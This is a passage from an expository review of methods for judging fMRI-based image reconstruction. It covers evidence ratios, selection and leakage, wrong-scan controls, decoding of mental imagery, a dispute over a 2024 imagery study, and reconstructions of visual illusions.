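Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, propose a more general way to judge a result. Both also worked on the study of spurious reconstructions, so this proposal comes from the critics' own group. They ask how much a convincing result should change our belief that the picture carries information from the brain about the particular stimulus. Bayes' rule gives the answer as a ratio:

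evidence = P(convincing | information present) / P(convincing | information absent)

We multiply the odds we held beforehand by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Looking realistic is weak evidence that a reconstruction is genuine, because the generator makes both genuine and spurious reconstructions look like photographs. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's illustrative figures, a genuine reconstruction looks realistic with probability 0.95 and a spurious one with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a realistic picture would raise someone's confidence that the reconstruction is genuine from 50% to 51%.

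Now suppose the test is to use the reconstruction to pick the true photograph from 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction might succeed with probability 0.9, and a spurious one with probability 0.01, which is chance. Success is then 90 times as likely with a genuine reconstruction, and would raise the same person's confidence that it is genuine from 50% to 99%. The pictures and the scans could be identical in both cases. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a striking picture can be weak evidence.

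The paper also explains why viewers overestimate such evidence. A viewer may feel that a good match was one of a million possibilities, when the generator produces only about 50 distinguishable kinds of picture. If a genuine decoder succeeds 90% of the time, the viewer will assume a likelihood ratio of 900,000 instead of 45. Higher resolution widens this gap because it increases the number of pictures the viewer can imagine without adding information from the brain.

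A gallery of successes adds less than its length suggests if the successes share a cause. For n results with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the effective number of independent results is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, a hundred pictures count as about nine independent ones, and a thousand count as about ten.

### How selection and leakage weaken it

The chance of success without information from the brain depends on the whole research process. If one attempt succeeds by luck with probability γ, and the researchers make m independent attempts and report the best, the probability becomes

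1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ

The attempts may differ in random seed, score, participant or how the data were prepared. With γ = 0.01, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success by luck.

Leakage means that information about the right answer reaches the decoder or the score by a route other than the scan, for example because test photographs were used to choose the decoder's features. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe it with a degree of leakage λ and a probability r that a leaked analysis succeeds when the brain information is absent:

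γ_λ = (1 − λ)γ + λr

The table applies both formulas to the identification test with 100 candidates. It assumes 20 attempts for selection, and λ = 0.1 and r = 0.9 for leakage. It also keeps a genuine decoder's probability of success fixed at 0.9, although selection would raise it a little.

| Procedure | Success without brain information | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no leakage | 0.01 | 90 |
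| Best of 20 attempts | 0.18 | 4.9 |
| One attempt with leakage | 0.10 | 9.1 |
| Best of 20 attempts with leakage | 0.88 | 1.0 |

Selection and leakage need different remedies. Researchers can limit selection by fixing the procedure in advance, or correct for it by counting the attempts. To prevent leakage, they need test data that played no part in building or choosing the decoder.

### Running the decoder on the wrong scan

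A null-signal control measures how often a decoder would succeed without the relevant brain information. Researchers run the decoder on an input that cannot contain that information and score the result as usual. Kamitani and Shirakawa stress that the control must go through the entire procedure, including any selection of the best picture. If researchers keep the best of five pictures for each real scan, they must do the same for each null input. The shuffled-voxel experiment on the diffusion decoders worked this way.

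The choice of null input affects the answer.

| Null input | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Random numbers in both training and testing | How well the prior does when the decoder can learn nothing from the brain |
| A trained decoder, given the response to an unrelated photograph | How well realistic but irrelevant brain activity does |
| A trained decoder, given the response to another photograph of the same category | How well the category alone does |

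*Seeing Without Seeing*, by a different group from the critics, combines the last two controls into one measure, neural dependence. This is the average score with the right scan minus the average with the wrong one, using the same random seeds for both. Dividing it by how far the right-scan score exceeds chance gives the share of the success that depends on the right scan.

Suppose a decoder passes 96% of two-way comparisons. Given responses to unrelated photographs instead, it passes 50%, which is chance, so the neural dependence is 46 percentage points, or 100% of its success above chance. Given responses to other photographs of the same category, it passes 94%, so the neural dependence is only 2 points, or about 4% of its success above chance. Almost everything the decoder recovered was therefore the category. According to the review, nobody has yet validated the measure on independent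 data, and a positive result within a category does not show that every detail in the picture comes from the brain.

### Candidates from the same category

A spurious decoder performs at chance among 100 candidates only if the candidates are hard enough to tell apart. Suppose the spurious decoder recovers the category perfectly and nothing else, while another decoder picks the exact photograph 90% of the time.

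| Candidates | Success from category alone | Evidence ratio for detail beyond the category |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of 100 categories | 100% | 0.9 |
| Ten from each of 10 categories | 10% | 9 |
| All 100 from one category | 1% | 90 |

Success in the first row is not evidence for the better decoder. If the candidates are a zebra, an aeroplane and 98 other things, a decoder can succeed just by recognising a zebra.

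Harder candidates usually lower the genuine decoder's accuracy too, but they can still strengthen the evidence. If the decoder succeeds only 30% of the time among 100 zebras, the ratio is 30, compared with 9 for a 90% success rate in the mixed set.

Even when all the candidates are zebras, a decoder may succeed by recovering something simple, such as the brightness of the background. Matching the candidates for brightness and colour would rule this out. Kamitani and Shirakawa also recommend testing on categories absent from training. They suggest using several tests that can fail independently, because developers tend to optimise any single score that becomes a standard.

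### Scores that reuse the decoder's features

Some decoders search for a picture x whose features Φ(x) match the features y decoded from the scan. If the search succeeds, Φ(x) is nearly equal to y, so comparing Φ(x) with the features of the true photograph mostly retests how accurate y is and reveals little about the picture itself.

In the three-pixel example, let the two features be x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃. If the stimulus is (0, 1, 0) and the decoder returns (1, 0, 1), the features match exactly, but every pixel is wrong.

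Shirakawa and colleagues found this effect when they reanalyzed a study of imagined pictures, making reconstructions from decoded CLIP features alone. Two-way comparisons based on CLIP features identified the correct target about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Comparisons based on pixel correlation were close to chance, and the reconstructions looked quite different from the targets. The critics' group ran this test on only ten photographs, but the problem follows from the design of the score.

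The 75% is evidence that the decoded CLIP features contain some information about the target, but it does not show that the picture resembles the target. To show that, researchers need human judgements or a measure that played no part in making the picture. The standard CLIP score has the same weakness, to a lesser degree, when researchers use it to evaluate decoders guided by CLIP features.

### Changing or removing parts of the response

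Wang and colleagues tested their decoder, Neurons++, by altering the scan and observing the effect. In one experiment, they took the responses to two film clips, rᵢ and rⱼ, and made new responses along the line between them:

r = rⱼ + α(rⱼ − rᵢ)

Negative values of α move the response towards the first clip, and positive values move it beyond the second. The reconstructed frames changed smoothly in the expected direction, so the decoder is unlikely to be ignoring its input, but the researchers treat the result as qualitative.

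They also set the voxels of one brain region at a time to zero and measured how much the decoded CLIP features changed. The eight regions they tested included areas that respond to faces, places and movement. If the decoder uses the regions sensibly, removing the face area should change the features most when the person saw a face. For each clip, they therefore calculated the rank correlation across regions between the effect of removing a region and how active it had been. The correlation averaged 0.63, compared with 0.27 when they paired the effects with activity from another clip.

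To check whether large regions mattered more simply because of their size, the researchers randomly divided the same voxels into eight groups of the original sizes. The difference between matching and mismatched clips was 0.36 for the real regions and about 0.06 for the random groups.

This control does not rule out that some of the correlation arises without training. Setting very active voxels to zero changes the input more than setting quiet ones to zero, so even a decoder with random weights would tend to react most to the loss of active regions. Random groups hide this effect because they mix active and quiet voxels. Repeating the analysis with an untrained decoder would show how much of the correlation comes from training. The experiment also measured only the decoded features, so the finished pictures may depend on the regions to a different degree.

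In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues set all the voxels in one region to a high value and reduced the others to a tenth. Strengthening the face area raised the average score for face content in the pictures from 0.67 to almost 1, and strengthening the place area raised the score for place content from 0.26 to 0.40. In both cases the other score fell. The altered responses were unlike any natural scan, and one of the effects was unstable in two additional participants.

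A decoder that recovered only categories could pass all three tests. Faces would appear when activity in the face area was strong, and the generator would supply the rest. Testing finer detail requires an alteration with a more specific predicted effect, such as a change in one part of the picture.

### Testing an imagined decoder

Suppose a laboratory claims that its decoder recovers the layout of a scene, including which way animals and vehicles face. The laboratory reports a two-way identification score of 96% and a gallery of realistic pictures.

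For a new test, the laboratory chooses 400 photographs, 20 from each of 20 categories absent from training, and mirrors half of them at random before showing them in the scanner. It decides in advance to generate one picture per scan. A decoder that recovered only the category would pass nearly 98% of two-way comparisons on this set, so the 96% does not support the claim. People who know nothing about the decoder then match each picture to one of the 20 photographs in its category.

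| Test | Imagined result | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the pictures look realistic | 92%, against 90% with the wrong scan | None, because the test cannot support the claim either |
| Match each picture to one of 20 photographs in its category | 30% correct | About 5%, which is chance |
| Repeat the matching with the response to another photograph in the category | 5% correct | Close to 30% |
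| Give the generator the true features and repeat the matching | 80% correct | About 5%, because the generator could not show the layout |
| Repeat the matching with bottlenecks of 10 and 50 numbers | 12% and 24% correct | No improvement over random input at any size |
| Remove voxels that respond to the left half of the view | The left half of the picture changes most | The same change as after removing equally active voxels elsewhere |
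| Compare each picture with the photograph shown and its mirror image | 78% closer to the one shown | About 50% |

The third test would reveal a faulty procedure. Suppose the laboratory had generated five pictures per scan and kept the one most like the true photograph. If each picture had a 5% chance of a correct match, the kept picture would match about 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the time even with the wrong scans. A 30% match rate with the right scans would then be much weaker evidence.

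If the curve in the bottleneck test levelled off at ten numbers and the matching stayed well above chance, it would mean that ten numbers were enough for this task. It would not count against the claim.

The mirror test comes closest to isolating the brain's contribution to one detail, the direction the subject faces. A photograph and its mirror image show the same category, colours and textures, and an ordinary image prior gives them about the same probability. The laboratory also chose at random which one to show, so a decoder that always drew zebras facing left would be right about half the time. With 400 photographs, chance alone would rarely give a score above 55%. A score near 50% would count heavily against the claim that the decoder recovers direction, even if it passed every other test.

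## Reconstructing mental images and illusions

The tests so far compare a reconstruction with the picture that was on the screen. When a person imagines a scene, the researcher never observes what the decoder is supposed to recover, and so has to compare the reconstruction with a substitute, usually a picture the person memorised earlier, or a word.

### A target nobody can observe

In *Seeing Without Seeing*, their November 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the stand-in and the imagined content the proxy gap. Let m be the memorised picture, s the image the person actually forms, and z the reconstruction. Researchers want the distance from z to s but can measure only the distance from z to m. The triangle inequality limits the discrepancy:

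| ‖z − m‖ − ‖z − s‖ | ≤ ‖m − s‖

The right-hand side is the proxy gap itself, so nobody knows how large the limit is.

In the three-pixel example, suppose a person memorises the white dot, (0, 1, 0), but later imagines (0, 0.7, 0.3). A decoder that recovers the imagined picture perfectly has a measured error of 0.42. Another decoder detects only that the person is thinking of the dot and returns the memorised picture, so its measured error is 0, and it scores better despite recovering less. Extra trials do not remove this bias, because it depends on how well the person imagines and how the experimenter prompts them. For human ratings and identification tests, even the inequality does not hold in general.

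How good the stand-in is depends on the task.

| Task | Example | Can researchers score the reconstruction against an image? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a picture in mind | A picture appears for four seconds, then the person imagines it | Yes, but the response may still contain traces of seeing it |
| Recalling a learned picture | A letter prompts a picture memorised before the session | Yes, against the memorised picture |
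| Imagining from a word or description | The person imagines "a banana" | No, unless the description fixes the image |

With a description as specific as "a red circle above a blue square", researchers could draw the target image themselves and never show it to participants. Zhang and colleagues found no study that had done this. In every study they reviewed that scored reconstructions against images, people recalled pictures they had learned. This leaves open whether decoders can reconstruct something a person has newly composed. It also makes it harder to rule out the prior as the source of a match, since a generator given only the category may produce something close to the memorised picture. For content without a target image, Zhang and colleagues suggest asking people to draw or describe what they imagined, or testing whether reconstructions of one person's repeated attempts resemble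 each other more than they resemble other people's.

### From seen pictures to imagined ones

Nearly all the decoders learn from responses to seen pictures, because recordings of imagery are scarce. They can reconstruct imagined pictures only if imagining a picture evokes a response similar to the one evoked by seeing it. The two kinds of response overlap, but *MIRAGE* cites evidence that responses to imagined pictures are noisier, vary in fewer ways and contain less spatial detail.

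In *NSD-Imagery*, Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues (2025) measured how well decoders work when people imagine pictures instead of seeing them. The eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) memorised a letter for each of 18 stimuli, then returned for another session. Six stimuli were simple patterns of black bars, six were complex pictures (five photographs and a painting), and six were concepts, such as "banana" and "stripes". In some runs, participants saw a picture with its letter for three seconds. In later runs, they saw only the letter and an empty frame, and had three seconds to imagine the picture in the frame. They then rated how vivid the imagined picture was.

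Participants viewed each stimulus 8 times and tried to imagine it 16 times, and the main results use averaged responses. Averaging reduces noise, but if a person imagined a surfer slightly differently each time, it also blends those versions.

Kneeland and colleagues tested five decoders trained on NSD's photographs: MindEye, MindEye2, Brain-Diffuser, the method of Shen and colleagues, and that of Takagi and Nishimoto. Online raters saw the original picture and two reconstructions, and chose the reconstruction that looked more like the original. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Both reconstructions came from the same decoder and participant, but one used the response to a different stimulus of the same type, so raters could not pick the right one by its realism. The table also includes MIRAGE, a later decoder from Kneeland's group.

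| Decoder | Seen | Imagined | Drop, in percentage points | Drop without the concept words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84.22% | 78.30% | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.13% | 73.95% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Shen and colleagues | 74.52% | 66.15% | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| MindEye | 84.29% | 73.00% | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| MindEye2 | 83.05% | 56.96% | 26.1 | 25.5 |

Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder was near chance in both conditions, so Zhang and colleagues leave it out of their range of 5.9 to 26.1 points. The ranking also changes, with MindEye2 within about a point of the best decoder on seen pictures but last on imagined ones. It scored 50.2% on imagined bars and crosses, no better than guessing. The review compiled these figures from two publications and presents the new ranking as a warning sign, not as the result of a controlled experiment.

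The published drops compare scores on different sets of stimuli, because the imagined scores include the concept words and the seen scores do not. The last column excludes the concept words and weights simple and complex stimuli equally. By this measure, Brain-Diffuser loses the least, and MindEye2 still loses far more than the others. MIRAGE also had an advantage, because its developers chose one of its main settings using imagery scans from the four other participants, who had imagined the same 18 stimuli.

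These results are less encouraging than the title of the same group's earlier conference abstract, *fMRI vision reconstruction methods robustly generalize to mental imagery* (2024). Some decoders generalise fairly well, but a decoder that scores highly on seen pictures is not necessarily one of them.

### Why the best decoders on photographs can fail

MindEye2 translates voxels with a nonlinear network and guides its generator with 427,648 image features. MIRAGE uses ridge regression and only 768 image features, along with features of a caption. Replacing MIRAGE's regression with networks like those of MindEye and MindEye2 lowered scores for both seen and imagined pictures. Larger sets of image features also worked less well. A flexible network may learn to use fine patterns in the response that are reliable when a person sees a photograph but lost in noise when they imagine one.

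Imagining a picture may produce a weaker version of the response to seeing it, or the brain may represent imagined pictures differently. If the response is only weaker, rescaling it and averaging more attempts should help; otherwise, decoders will need training on imagery. In one study that Zhang and colleagues describe, classifiers trained on seen objects and tested on imagined ones, or the reverse, were right about half the time, compared with 25% by chance. In the early areas that map the visual field, however, only classifiers trained and tested on seen objects beat chance. This suggests that those areas represent imagined objects differently, although noise could also hide a shared representation. The review proposes comparing a decoder that only rescales each region's response with one refitted to imagery, which could be done with existing data.

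When people imagine a picture instead of viewing it, reconstructions lose more of its detail than of its identity. MIRAGE keeps 83% of its advantage over chance in the human test but only 47% of its pixel correlation, which falls from 0.221 to 0.104. NSD's photographs also influence its reconstructions. For example, surfers, which are common in NSD, come out better than birds. For imagined bars and crosses, MIRAGE often gets the broad structure right but fills in seemingly random objects.

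The simple patterns are therefore the more informative part of the human test. A decoder that recognises only a picture's subject matter could tell a surfer from a plate of doughnuts, but not a horizontal bar from a vertical one. MIRAGE's score of 73.9% on imagined patterns is good evidence that some information about shape and orientation comes from the brain. Its score of 83.2% on complex pictures may depend much more on recognising their subject matter.

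Eighteen stimuli are too few to train a decoder, so progress also depends on new recordings. *AVID* (2026) introduces an fMRI dataset of visual imagery prompted by sound.

### Neural dependence and ten items to report

The wrong-scan comparison in the human test resembles neural dependence, Zhang and colleagues' proposed measure of how much a score falls with the wrong scan. The stricter version, which uses a scan from the same category, would be hard to apply to NSD-Imagery because the dataset has so few pictures in each category.

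High neural dependence within a category would show that the output depends on the particular response, but the proxy gap would remain because the score would still compare that output with the memorised picture rather than with what the person imagined.

The measure is the first item in the review's proposed checklist for imagery studies. Zhang and colleagues applied the checklist to ten studies and recorded whether each paper reported each item fully enough for a reader to check it. Some items did not apply to every study, because studies that decode only a category have no pictures to select.

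| What to report | Mistake it guards against | Studies reporting it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with the wrong brain response | Taking the generator's output for decoding | 1 |
| Results for categories absent from training | Taking classification for generalisation | 4 |
| Separate scores for visual detail and meaning | Letting one good score hide a poor one | 0 |
| Vividness of imagery, and its relation to the score | Blaming the decoder for a person's weak imagery | 0 |
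| Recovery of seen pictures from their true features | Blaming the decoder for the generator's errors | 0 |
| Clusters and overlap in the training and test images | Missing a decoder's confinement to familiar categories | 0 |
| A fixed rule for choosing pictures | Showing only lucky results | 3 |
| Separate imagery episodes for training and testing | Decoding slow drifts in the recording | 9 |
| Whether people held, recalled or generated the content | Presenting recall as generation | 9 |
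| Whether the eyes were open or closed | Taking an effect of eye closure for imagery | 2 |

No study reported every applicable item in a form that readers could fully check. This finding concerns reporting rather than the studies' quality, and several studies predate the concerns behind the list. The reviewers added six of the items while applying the list, and no second person scored the studies independently. Two of the gaps would be fairly easy to fill. The recovery check needs only the generator and the seen pictures, and researchers can measure clustering from images and predictions they already have.

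### The dispute over imagined photographs

One of the ten studies, *Mental image reconstruction from human brain activity* (Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima, 2024), has been disputed in detail. It reported reconstructing natural pictures that people had imagined. The Japan Science and Technology Agency called this the first successful reconstruction of mental imagery regardless of the type of image.

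The study reused recordings by Shen and colleagues, in which three people recalled 25 memorised pictures, 10 natural and 15 artificial. Shen's group had obtained recognisable reconstructions of imagined shapes but not of imagined natural pictures. Like Shen's method, the new one searches for a picture whose features match those decoded from the brain. It also uses CLIP features, a different image generator, and random noise during the last part of the search. The noise is meant to draw samples from the posterior.

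Koide-Majima and colleagues evaluated their method by testing whether each reconstruction was closer to the correct natural picture than to another one. According to their web page *FAQ (English)*, it was closer in 75.3% of comparisons, versus 50.3% for the older method and 50% expected by chance.

Shirakawa and colleagues reanalysed the study in 2025 with its published code and decoded features. Their main objections concern selection:

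- The main figures show reconstructions from one participant. Those from the other two, in the supplement, look noticeably worse.
- Pictures missing from the paper came out worse than the published examples, even for the featured participant.
- Repeated runs on the same brain data gave different pictures, and none consistently matched the quality of the published ones.

This is strong evidence that the examples in the main figures were not typical, but it does not show how the original team chose them. Shirakawa and colleagues could not repeat the original runs exactly because the released code did not fix its random starting points and they could not fully control this randomness themselves.

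They also objected that the identification test was circular, because it compared pictures using the same features that the search had matched. The FAQ describes this choice as fair, since the test scored each method with the similarity measure that method was based on. But this makes the two percentages hard to compare, because both the method and the measure change. A fair test would apply one independent measure to both methods.

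The reanalysis removed the noise, the CLIP features, or both, and compared the three resulting versions with the full method on measures that the search had not used. No version was consistently best, and the full method was barely better than the version with neither addition. All four versions used the new image generator, though, so the whole system could still be better than the one from 2019.

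The noise had little effect partly because of a setting called temperature. If L is the mismatch between a picture's features and the decoded ones, the method treats the likelihood as proportional to

exp(−L / T)

If one picture is twice as likely as another at a temperature T of 1, the same difference in L makes it 2^1,000,000 times as likely at the study's setting of 0.000001, so the search has practically no chance of moving to the less likely picture. The noise steps were also very small, and pixel values changed by an average of only about 5 on a 0–255 scale between the start and end of the noisy phase. Raising the temperature or the step size did not help, and often damaged the structure of the picture. The method also kept only its last picture, so even if the sampling had worked, it would not have shown how many different pictures fitted the response.

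Human judgements might have settled some of this. Koide-Majima and colleagues say in the FAQ that they had prepared a test with human raters but left it out because ratings vary with the raters and none of the five reviewers had asked for it. Variation between raters is a reason to use many of them, as Kneeland and colleagues later did. The FAQ is undated and does not mention the reanalysis, and the team does not appear to have published a formal reply.

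Here too, the critics belong to the laboratory that developed the older method. Kei Majima, an author of the disputed study, also co-wrote Shen's 2019 paper and the original study of spurious reconstructions. One of the critics' comparisons is uneven, because people identified over 80% of the older method's imagery reconstructions when the images were shapes, while the disputed 75.3% is for natural pictures. The claim that the new method reconstructs arbitrary imagined pictures remains unproven. The human tests on NSD-Imagery give firmer evidence of a narrower ability to tell a few memorised pictures apart.

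### When the experience differs from the picture

Visual illusions avoid part of the problem with imagery because the experimenter knows exactly what is on the screen, and people's reports of how their experience differs from it agree much more than their reports of mental images do. In *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity*, Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues (2023) used this difference to test whether a decoder would recover the picture on the screen or the illusory experience.

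In one illusion, two sets of parallel black lines meet, offset by half the spacing between lines. People see a faint line along the join, although none is drawn there. In the other, called neon colour spreading, red segments continue a pattern of black lines or shapes, and the red seems to fill the grey space between them.

Seven people viewed these images in Kyoto. The decoders had been trained on brain responses to 3,200 natural images. They translated each response into features of a recognition network, and a generator turned those features into a picture. The researchers reconstructed a picture from each trial separately and measured the direction of its most prominent line.

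When the illusory line was at right angles to the real ones, 61.1% of 275 reconstructions had a main direction closer to the illusory line than to the real ones. This is only modestly above the 50% expected from random directions, but the directions clustered around both the illusory line and the real lines, as one would expect if the response contained information about both.

An illusory line in the output is useful evidence because a decoder that only copied the stimulus would not produce one. The line could still come from the generator or from how the decoder translates responses, so the study needed several controls.

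| Control | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Give the generator the image's true features, with noise like that in the decoded ones | Almost no reconstructions favoured the illusory direction | The generator adds the line to any such image |
| Show fewer real lines, which weakens the illusion | The illusory direction was about as common with 9 lines as with 19, but less so with 3 | The decoder adds a line at right angles to any set of lines |
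| Compare places where people see the illusory line with places where they don't | The illusory direction was more common where people see it | The output has a general bias towards one direction |
| Use two other kinds of generator | The illusory features still appeared | One generator's training produced the effect |

The test with true features, a form of the recovery check, is the most direct control for the generator. Adding noise to these features matters because a generator might produce false lines only when its input is as imprecise as decoded features. The diffusion generator added some details, such as flower-like shapes, but these were not what the test was checking for.

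The researchers also showed people images with a real line in place of the illusory one. Both kinds of image produced similar reconstructions, though in V1 to V3 the illusory line was weaker than the real one. This helps explain why the decoder reconstructs a line that isn't in the image. If an illusory and a real line evoke similar responses, the response alone cannot fully distinguish them. The decoder was trained on natural images, where such a response usually comes from a real line, so it produces one. The reconstruction then matches what the person experienced rather than the image on the screen, and a high pixel correlation with that image would count against it.

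Results for illusory colour were similar but less consistent. In one version of neon colour spreading, narrowing the black lines breaks the illusion while leaving the red segments unchanged. In all seven people, reconstructions from the whole visual cortex showed more red in the illusory area for the intact image than for the broken one. In another version, with red wedges set into black discs, the difference was significant in only three of six people. Real red in the same area was easier to recover from early visual areas than illusory red, so the two may share less of their representation there.

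The experiments cannot establish that the decoded activity causes the experience. For instance, the ends of the real lines form a row exactly where people see the illusory line, and some of the response may reflect that row whether or not the person notices a line. Researchers could help separate the response to the row from activity related to seeing the line by showing the same image many times, near the point where the illusion fades, and asking after each trial whether the person saw the line. If the line appeared in the reconstruction more often when the person reported seeing it, the difference could not come from the image, since the image never changed.
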